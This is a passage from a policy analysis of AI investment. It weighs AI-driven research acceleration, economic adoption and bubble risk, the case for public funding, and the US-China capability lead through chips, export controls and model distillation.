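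Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this calculation leaves out the gains from choosing better experiments. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the TasteVal trend would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the plausible range. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Companies still pay many researchers and spend heavily on experiments, so they are probably below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

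The speedup from AI can also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at, and progress then slows until the other parts improve.

### What it means for fast investment

Supporters of fast investment can argue that a lead now compounds. If a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader and both double their pace, those six months now hold as much progress as a year did before, so the capability gap doubles even though the lead in months is the same. If the leader also keeps its best models for its own researchers, as Anthropic did with several this year, the follower works with weaker tools and may fall further behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could open large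 gaps in power between companies or countries. This argument does not settle whether such a gap would bring dominance.

The weak point in the argument that a lead compounds is that a follower can buy or copy the leader's tools within months of release and skip experiments the leader has already shown to be useless. METR's assessment compared Anthropic with its own past, not with any rival, so it provides no direct evidence that a lead compounds.

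Opponents can reply that the speed-up depended less on capital than the case for investment assumes, because training compute did not grow any faster. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument about 2024 and 2025. It estimates that the turn to reinforcement learning gave developers about two years' worth of ordinary progress without making compute costs rise faster than before. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 and 2027, but METR's evidence from Anthropic so far points the other way.

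But compute still matters a great deal. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though its growth did not speed up enough to explain the faster progress. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling compute every year multiplies research input by about 1.6 (3^0.45) even if AI gives no help. AI assistants need chips too, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These are good reasons for AI companies to buy more chips, which they are already doing.

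Faster progress also makes new data centres harder to time. If the pace doubled, a data centre that takes two years to build would open after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. That strengthens the case for starting early, but the most important advances may still come before it opens. If the acceleration is brief, the new capacity would arrive after it had ended.

Faster progress also leaves less time to check each new model. In September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. AI will also speed up some safety research, since agents can write code for it as easily as for anything else. However, AI helps most where a program can score the result, and no program can score whether a model will behave well in an untested situation. Research on training methods may therefore speed up sooner than research on safeguards.

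AI research could also speed up further without economic output rising at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones.

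## From capability to economic return

Better models make a country richer only when people use them to work differently. Premise 3, the claim that more capable AI brings great economic value, therefore depends on steps that no benchmark measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call these steps invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

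For example, a developer might invent a model that can read long documents, and a software firm might turn it into a product that drafts decisions on insurance claims. Diffusion happens as more insurers decide to buy the product. At first, each insurer will probably add the software to its old way of working, with the same staff checking the same forms. The large savings come later, if the insurer changes who handles which claims, what they check and who answers for mistakes.

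### Why adoption may take decades

Factories went through something similar with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it saved little at first. The gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn what worked by trial and error.

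Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem. Hospitals that know about failures like this have good reason to wait for evidence that a tool works, and regulators often require them to.

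Even popular tools may take up little of the working day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours involved it. Researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used it. At that rate, a 5% rise in national productivity would require people to use AI in a fifth of all work hours. A better model would raise the gain per hour, but raising use from 3% to 20% of hours depends mostly on habits, training and management.

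Narayanan and Kapoor's argument matters for investment because they say it holds however fast AI methods improve. If an insurer needs eight years to reorganise around AI, a model that arrives six months sooner brings the benefit forward by at most six months, and probably less, since the company could have started reorganising with the older model. On this view, public money spent on speeding up frontier AI development buys very little growth.

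### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospital to buy anything. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The paper argues that adoption is this fast because people can consult a language model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without redesigning their work.

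These surveys have the same weakness as the 40% figure, because they count people who have used AI at all and don't measure how much of their work they do with it. The group's more important argument is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled users with few regulators to satisfy, and METR's evidence from Anthropic supports the claim that they put new models to work quickly. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to be able to help remove the remaining obstacles, including red tape.

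If that is right, slow adoption by insurers and hospitals wouldn't stop an AI system from transforming research or war. But a government can't use this reply to promise voters economic growth within a few years, because it doesn't apply to most firms. The group admits that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar concession. Its author thinks the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, and objects mainly to their comparison with electricity. The author argues that smartphones, search and social media spread in years, and that slow adoption by institutions reflects the institutions more than the technology.

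### What the 2026 data show

Revenue is the best evidence for fast adoption. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of the 2026 figure, so most of it measures intensity of use, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly found missing from the surveys. In October OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

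Together these revenues come to about $131 billion, or 0.13% of a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, which may be far more than they pay, or less if they are still experimenting at a loss.

National statistics are still more consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and pay were both rising. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet do, from start to finish, any job that existed in 2022.

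AI already adds to growth, but mostly through construction. The International Monetary Fund calls the current effect a "demand impulse", according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Spending on data centres raises output during construction, even if the buildings never become profitable. A rise in productivity would instead show up as firms producing more with the same number of workers.

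So "decades" looks too long for coding and perhaps for much desk work, where workers can easily check the results and start using the tool without permission. There is no comparable sign of fast adoption in hospitals or factories. Narayanan and Kapoor would also argue that early users are the easiest to win over, and revenue data from two companies cannot rule that out.

### Two models of the gain

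Economists who put numbers on the future disagree by more than the data can settle. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics with two colleagues, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

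productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP, for example, the gain would be 0.65%. Acemoglu took both inputs from existing studies of which tasks AI could help with and how much time it saved, so his ten-year estimate is based on the abilities of early models. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accepts that the formula follows from his assumptions but objects that he leaves out the biggest ways AI could raise productivity, above all its use in research, which might double the rate of productivity growth.

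In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute, and more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Compute not needed for training runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize people's long-run consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

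Tasks in the model depend on one another, so whatever AI cannot do holds back the rest. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, combines them like this:

effective labour = (average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With a negative ρ, the scarcest tasks count most. Epoch AI's default is −0.65. Suppose digital workers become so plentiful that automated tasks no longer limit anything. Effective labour then depends only on the share of tasks automated and on whether people who lose their tasks can move to the remaining ones. The formula gives these upper limits, compared with an economy without AI:

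| Share of tasks automated | People move to the remaining tasks | People cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.14× | 1.08× |
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 5.8× | 2.9× |
| 90% | 345× | 35× |

Output rises more slowly than effective labour because human and AI workers also need buildings and machines. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that world economic growth in its default simulations could pass 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks.

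In the default simulation, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners had promised $500 billion for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even a year sooner would be worth a large part of that $50 trillion.

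The two models differ in how many tasks they assume AI will be able to do. Acemoglu keeps the share small for ten years, while in GATE it rises with compute to 100%. If the share stopped at 5%, GATE's formula would allow a one-off rise in effective labour of at most 14%, too little to justify spending a quarter of world output. The 14% is still far more than Acemoglu's 0.66%, because the calculation assumes that digital workers cost almost nothing and start work as soon as they are able, whereas Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only part of the cost of each task.

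GATE assumes that full automation will come, so it cannot serve as evidence that it will. An added option makes the planner uncertain, but GATE still assumes that the true path ends in full automation. When Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, the best initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%.

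Both figures are far above any investment made so far. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for this gap, including fear of future taxes and regulation, the cost of robots, and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see. They themselves consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the IMF expects 3.4%. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, presents the results as a description of how the forces interact and not as precise predictions. Read that way, the results are a poor guide to next year's budget, but they are a fair reason to think that people who are certain AI will add less than 1% to output are overconfident.

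Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, take an intermediate position. They find that most past growth in American productivity came from shifting tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster. They expect AI to continue this shift and speed up growth over the next 75 years, but describe the acceleration as "remarkably slow". So even economists who expect AI to automate both production and research can expect a slow return if enough tasks remain that only people can do.

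### Whether the boom is a bubble

Investors, including governments, can lose money on AI even if the capability trend continues. Whether they lose money depends on how fast revenue grows compared with what companies have already promised to spend.

Anthropic's finances illustrate both sides of the dispute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to $900.9 billion, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That is roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue in October. Another year of strong growth could cover that, but if growth stalled, the company would still owe the money. The price range in its November filing valued it at up to $1.404 trillion, about 17 times its annualised revenue, so buyers of the shares are paying for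 several more years of strong growth.

How long chips keep their value matters almost as much as revenue. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.5 times a year, new chips will do about 3.4 times as much for the same money in three years, and a three-year-old chip should be worth about 30% of what it cost. An owner who spreads the cost evenly over six years would still value it at 50%, and would have reported higher profits than the market value justified. The largest American companies may invest $828 billion this year. Replacing everything they bought would take $138 billion a year if it lasted six years, which is about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and $276 billion a year if it lasted three.

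That comparison is too harsh, because buildings outlast chips, some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and companies such as Google and Meta also earn money from AI in their own products. The shortage of memory also keeps old chips in use and their rental prices high. But the shortage will end, and if it ends because demand has weakened, owners will see both prices and use fall.

Companies have quickly come to rely more on debt to pay for the AI boom. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were financing it mainly with their own capital, so a fall in AI shares need not spread to the wider financial system. By October 2026 the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those of borrowers that rating agencies consider safe), up from less than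 1% in 2024, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Some of the money invested in AI developers also returns to the investors as revenue. A chip maker or cloud company invests in a developer, which promises in return to buy its chips or cloud services. The IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. These deals are a sensible way to finance a young industry if the developers succeed. If a developer fails, its investor loses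 both the investment and a customer, and lenders who relied on the expected revenue lose money too.

Official warnings have grown stronger as the debt has grown. In April, the IMF (2026) thought the effect of circular financing on financial stability was modest. In October, it put a fall in AI markets among the three main risks to global finance. Its scenario for such a fall is still fairly mild, with output 0.4% lower and investment 1.3% lower by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it hard to be sure the damage would stay that small.

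### How a bubble could burst while capability keeps rising

When AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which Aschenbrenner named after his essays, was among the investors that lost money. The fund had borrowed heavily to hold a few AI investments, and when their price dropped, lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell. His capability forecasts had done well by then, so he is an unusually clear example of someone who was largely right about the technology and still lost money on it. The Bank of England found that forced selling had made the July fall worse but that it did not spread to core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In November the Bank noted that frontier models had kept improving while investors' expectations of AI earnings repeatedly swung.

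Share prices depend on who will keep the gains from AI, which benchmarks don't measure. If several developers sell models of similar quality, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit, which is good for the economy but bad for shareholders. Better methods can also hurt chip owners by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. The IMF sees growing signs that AI may need less investment than expected and that its economic gains may be smaller. Only the smaller gains would be bad for the public.

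Lenders want repayment within a few years. If firms take fifteen years to reorganise around AI, the companies that borrowed to build data centres could go bankrupt long before the gains arrive. New owners would then buy the data centres cheaply and run them, as happened with railways and fibre-optic cables.

A crash would still slow the trend eventually, because most of the growth in training compute has come from bigger budgets. Installed chips would keep working, and developers might even rent them at lower prices, but orders for new ones would fall. The delay could be months or years, depending on whether Ho's or Gundlach's estimate of efficiency gains is closer to the truth. A government that stepped in after a crash would find chips, engineers and electricity much cheaper than today, which is a reason not to spend everything at the top of a boom.

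### Why add public money?

Private investors will build a data centre without a subsidy if they expect it to be profitable. If they expect it to lose money, a government that wants to subsidise it has to explain why its judgement is better than theirs. Economists therefore look for a market failure, a reason why private incentives lead to a worse result for society than some other arrangement would.

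Companies are usually said to do less research than would be best for everyone because their knowledge leaks. A company that discovers a better training method earns only part of its value, because rivals copy it. Leaks alone barely changed the best initial investment in the GATE simulation, even when developers saw only a tenth of the benefit of research. This may be because the prospect of full automation drives spending so strongly in GATE, and it may not hold for real laboratories. Either way, leaks are a much stronger argument for funding open research than for funding data centres, whose owners can charge for every hour of use.

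Knowledge also spills over from companies that use AI. The first insurer to reorganise around AI pays for all the mistakes, and its competitors copy whatever worked. Each insurer therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, which delays reorganisation, the slowest and most valuable step on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Public support for early users, with the results published, could shorten that wait. If adoption is the bottleneck, this support would also do more for growth than faster frontier development.

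Investors may also be too cautious, since a loss that would bankrupt a company is bearable when millions of taxpayers share it. But lenders and shareholders have so far funded AI on a scale that worries central banks, so it is hard to argue that they are too cautious in 2026.

Other market failures are reasons for restraint. Companies that do not pay for the accidents they cause will spend too little on preventing them, as steamboat operators and meatpackers did until they were regulated. That justifies safety rules, and perhaps public money for safety research, but not subsidies for faster development. Borrowers also ignore the damage their failure would do to others, so Vamvakidis and Wu want limits on the AI sector's debt and on banks' exposure to the sector.

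A government that borrowed to invest in the AI boom would add to that danger and put its own finances at greater risk. The Bank of England points out that investors' confidence in government debt now depends partly on hopes that AI will raise productivity. If those hopes faded, the government would lose money on its AI investments just as its tax revenue fell short of expectations and its borrowing costs rose.

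National security is the benefit that private investors have most reason to ignore. A company can sell a model to the army, but it cannot charge the whole population for being safer from rival countries. The value of that safety depends on what a lead in AI allows a country to do.

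## From capability to national advantage

The security case for frontier investment starts with the idea that AI will speed up the development of weapons and the science behind them. A country far enough ahead would then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every rival. On this view, no authoritarian state should hold that kind of power, so democracies must keep or widen their lead. Even if all of this is right, spending more money may not widen the lead.

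### Two versions of the argument

Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years, in technologies such as guided bombs and tank sights. He argues that a much shorter lead in superintelligence could be enough because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leader might even locate a rival's nuclear submarines and destroy them first, which would end nuclear deterrence. A dictator with such systems could also rule at home through robot police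 who never rebel.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over the best models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad and political stability during the transition. In its good scenario, the United States enforces its export controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If an American company then released a model that was as big a jump as Mythos, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

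Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. It asks for stricter chip controls, bigger enforcement budgets for them, action against copying, and help selling American AI abroad. It does not ask the government to pay for larger training runs, so someone can believe strongly in the lead without favouring public investment in frontier models.

A lead also does less to curb authoritarian rule than either version suggests. Surveillance and censorship do not require the world's best model, and in Anthropic's good scenario China still gets Mythos-sized advances a year or two late. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both reply that the leader could use that time to bargain. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits and non-interference in its affairs, in exchange for rules against the spread of dangerous systems. That might protect other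 countries, but it would not loosen authoritarian rule within China.

### How analysts measure the lead

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago an American model first reached it. If an American model reached a score in March and a Chinese model reached it in October, the lead is seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to reach today's best American score. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. If American progress had doubled in speed and Chinese progress had not, China would need fourteen months to close a seven-month backward-looking gap to the current American frontier.

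Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months on its index between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a gap of four to 14 months. The careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months for late 2026. According to NDTV, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by four to seven months this year, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

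Some comparisons make the lead look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, but this is a difference in scores, and a few points can represent months of work. Individual releases can also mislead. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because other companies had released newer models.

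Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic finished training Mythos in January 2026 but didn't give it to selected partners until April. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

### What chips and copying contribute

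America's advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and capability suggests that this gap should put China about 13 months behind. The Institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, which rests partly on experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach other models.

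Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The table applies this formula to several ratios. The last column assumes that distillation always recovers half the lead.

| Compute ratio | What it represents | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | shares of the world's high-end AI compute, 2025 | 8 months | 4 months |
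| 16 | top laboratories today | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 | American laboratories double their compute | 16 months | 8 months |
| 48 | China loses all its American chips | 18 months | 9 months |
| 170 | ratio needed for 12 months despite distillation | 24 months | 12 months |

If these estimates are right, doubling the compute of every leading American laboratory would lengthen the lead by less than two months while distillation continues. Ending distillation would lengthen it by more than six months, even with no new chips. Anthropic's goal of at least a 12-month lead is therefore within reach if distillation ends, but almost impossible otherwise.

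The claim that distillation closes half the gap depends heavily on which compute ratio is used, as the first row shows. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five. That ratio predicts a lead of about eight months from chips alone, close to what Epoch AI measured, which leaves very little for distillation to explain. The 16-fold figure is probably better because it compares the companies that train the models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives it some support, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

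### Whether export controls work

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. With the Dutch government, it also blocks sales of the best chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since December 2024, it has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory. The aim is to limit how much compute China can buy or build.

Export controls have worked best at limiting China's production of AI chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. An analysis that Anthropic cites projects that the Chinese chip designer Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that China's older manufacturing process would be good enough and that electricity, which China can add quickly, would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China still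 has plenty of electricity, but it can't make enough chips and memory to use it for AI.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* covers a January meeting in Beijing where Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, thought China could catch up in that time but said the main obstacle was its lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

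The controls have done less to stop China from using American chips. 80,000 Hours projects that American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some Chinese companies buy chips that fall just below the legal limits, and others use smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. But most of this compute comes from renting, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia servers there, and planned to fly home with it.

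Despite these leaks, the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, according to an AI Futures Project estimate. With a fixed budget, that amounts to about two months in the formula above (3.25 × log₂ 1.6 ≈ 2.2). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with few chips can concentrate them on one good model, but then it has fewer for experiments and customers.

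Critics of the controls can point out that the measured gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 while the rules were in force. Supporters answer that the rules had many loopholes, and there is some evidence for this from cases where governments closed one. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This autumn the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Zhipu then postponed its releases and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. It also relays an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. A few weeks of reports can't show whether the effect will last, but they suggest that the rented chips mattered.

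Another worry is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, and DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei chips. Anthropic replies that China launched its major chip programmes years before the controls. Beijing's actions this year support that reply. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect domestic chipmakers.

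### Whether limits on distillation work

Developers routinely use distillation for legitimate purposes, often to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI sells tools for it. American companies object to large-scale copying through disguised accounts. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that, according to an Anthropic report, three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for this purpose. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages collected by five companies in five months.

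Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why copying has become so useful. American developers now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which models learn by trial and error. A company that copies a model gets its worked solutions without paying for the failed attempts. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

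Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut data harvesting by 90% to 99% and cost it perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that hiding reasoning protects coding ability least, because users can see each command a coding agent runs and test whether the result works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for hacking and AI research.

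People disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from copying. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and releasing better than independent invention. But companies that waited for published methods and cheaper training data would also show a steady lag. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese laboratories' papers.

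In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He acknowledged that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, which suggests that copying had helped a lot. His reason was that copying would never let the company overtake anyone. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this copying to that of engineers in the Soviet Union, which stayed in second place because they had orders to copy American microchips exactly.

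If Chinese developers depend heavily on following American ones, faster American progress speeds up theirs too. A pure follower stays the same number of months behind however fast the leader goes. American spending on frontier models would widen the lead in months only if the copying stopped or the leader withheld its best models. By the same reasoning, a slower leader would probably have slower followers, which matters for proposals to pace development.

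### Whether a lead of months brings dominance

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison depends on how much faster military technology would advance. If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A seven-month lead would equal about six years, which would be valuable but much smaller than the coalition's advantage. For seven months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual. METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and that progress is in software, which doesn't have to be manufactured as weapons do.

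The coalition also had to build its guided bombs and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit, but then the decisive advantage would come after physical work is automated, not when very capable models arrive. He admits that frictions could slow things down.

His argument that a lead of mere months could be enough therefore rests mainly on other means, above all superhuman hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces. Noahpinion, an economics blog, makes a similar case without superintelligence. In its scenario, China has far better models and uses them to break into American banks and erase people's savings. Nuclear weapons would be an absurd response, and the United States could not hack back because the better Chinese models would also defend China. The blog accepts that this depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. If the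 leader's models find and repair the flaws first, hacking will matter less than it does now. The scenario also leaves out sanctions, blockades and ordinary military force, which a country could use without having the better models.

Mythos is the closest thing to a trial so far. In August Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model had scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So a Chinese company matched Anthropic at finding flaws about seven months after Anthropic finished training the first Mythos, but was still well behind at exploiting them.

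During those months, developers with access to Mythos used it to repair software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The United States did not visibly dominate any other country, though this is a weak test because nobody is known to have tried. Anthropic argues that China would have used the same months to break into American infrastructure. That danger is serious enough to make a lead of several months worth having, but its benefit is time to repair software before an attacker has the same tool. That benefit also depends on how many hospitals, banks and power companies install the repairs.

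### What China wants

A lead in frontier models matters less if China is not competing mainly for the frontier. Brookings finds that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, adoption and integration into the rest of the economy, although DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

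In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, describes separate races between the two countries for frontier capability, adoption at home and adoption abroad. Graham Webster of Stanford argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country leads for some users. For example, a company that must run a strong model on its own machines, without the developer's permission, may find that only a Chinese model meets its needs.

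American hawks have two good replies. The first is that China's declared aims are ambitious. In 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The second is that adopting AI is also a way to gain power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese factories that use AI produce industrial data, which helps improve later AI systems. Even successful controls on training chips might not stop this, because open models need less compute to run.

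But the second reply weakens the case for frontier investment. If China's advantage comes from using good models in factories, a better American model in a data centre does not offset it. American firms would need to adopt AI faster. Chorzempa thinks China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many people assume.

China's aims could also change. Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that several experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is coming). If Aschenbrenner is right that Beijing will mobilise once the capabilities are obvious, a policy based on China's current indifference could soon be out of date.

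### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States needed before it could safely regulate the pace of its own AI development, and none had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and quotes Dario Amodei's wish to keep the lead "as large as possible".

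Qian thinks repeated claims that China is catching up in AI have more to do with fear than measurement. Epoch AI's index has consistently shown China well behind. Commentators who make these claims cite China's advantages in talent and data. Some famous researchers have returned from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China has a huge population and extensive surveillance, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian accepts that China has real strengths, but argues that few of them could turn into a lead at the frontier while it lacks chips.

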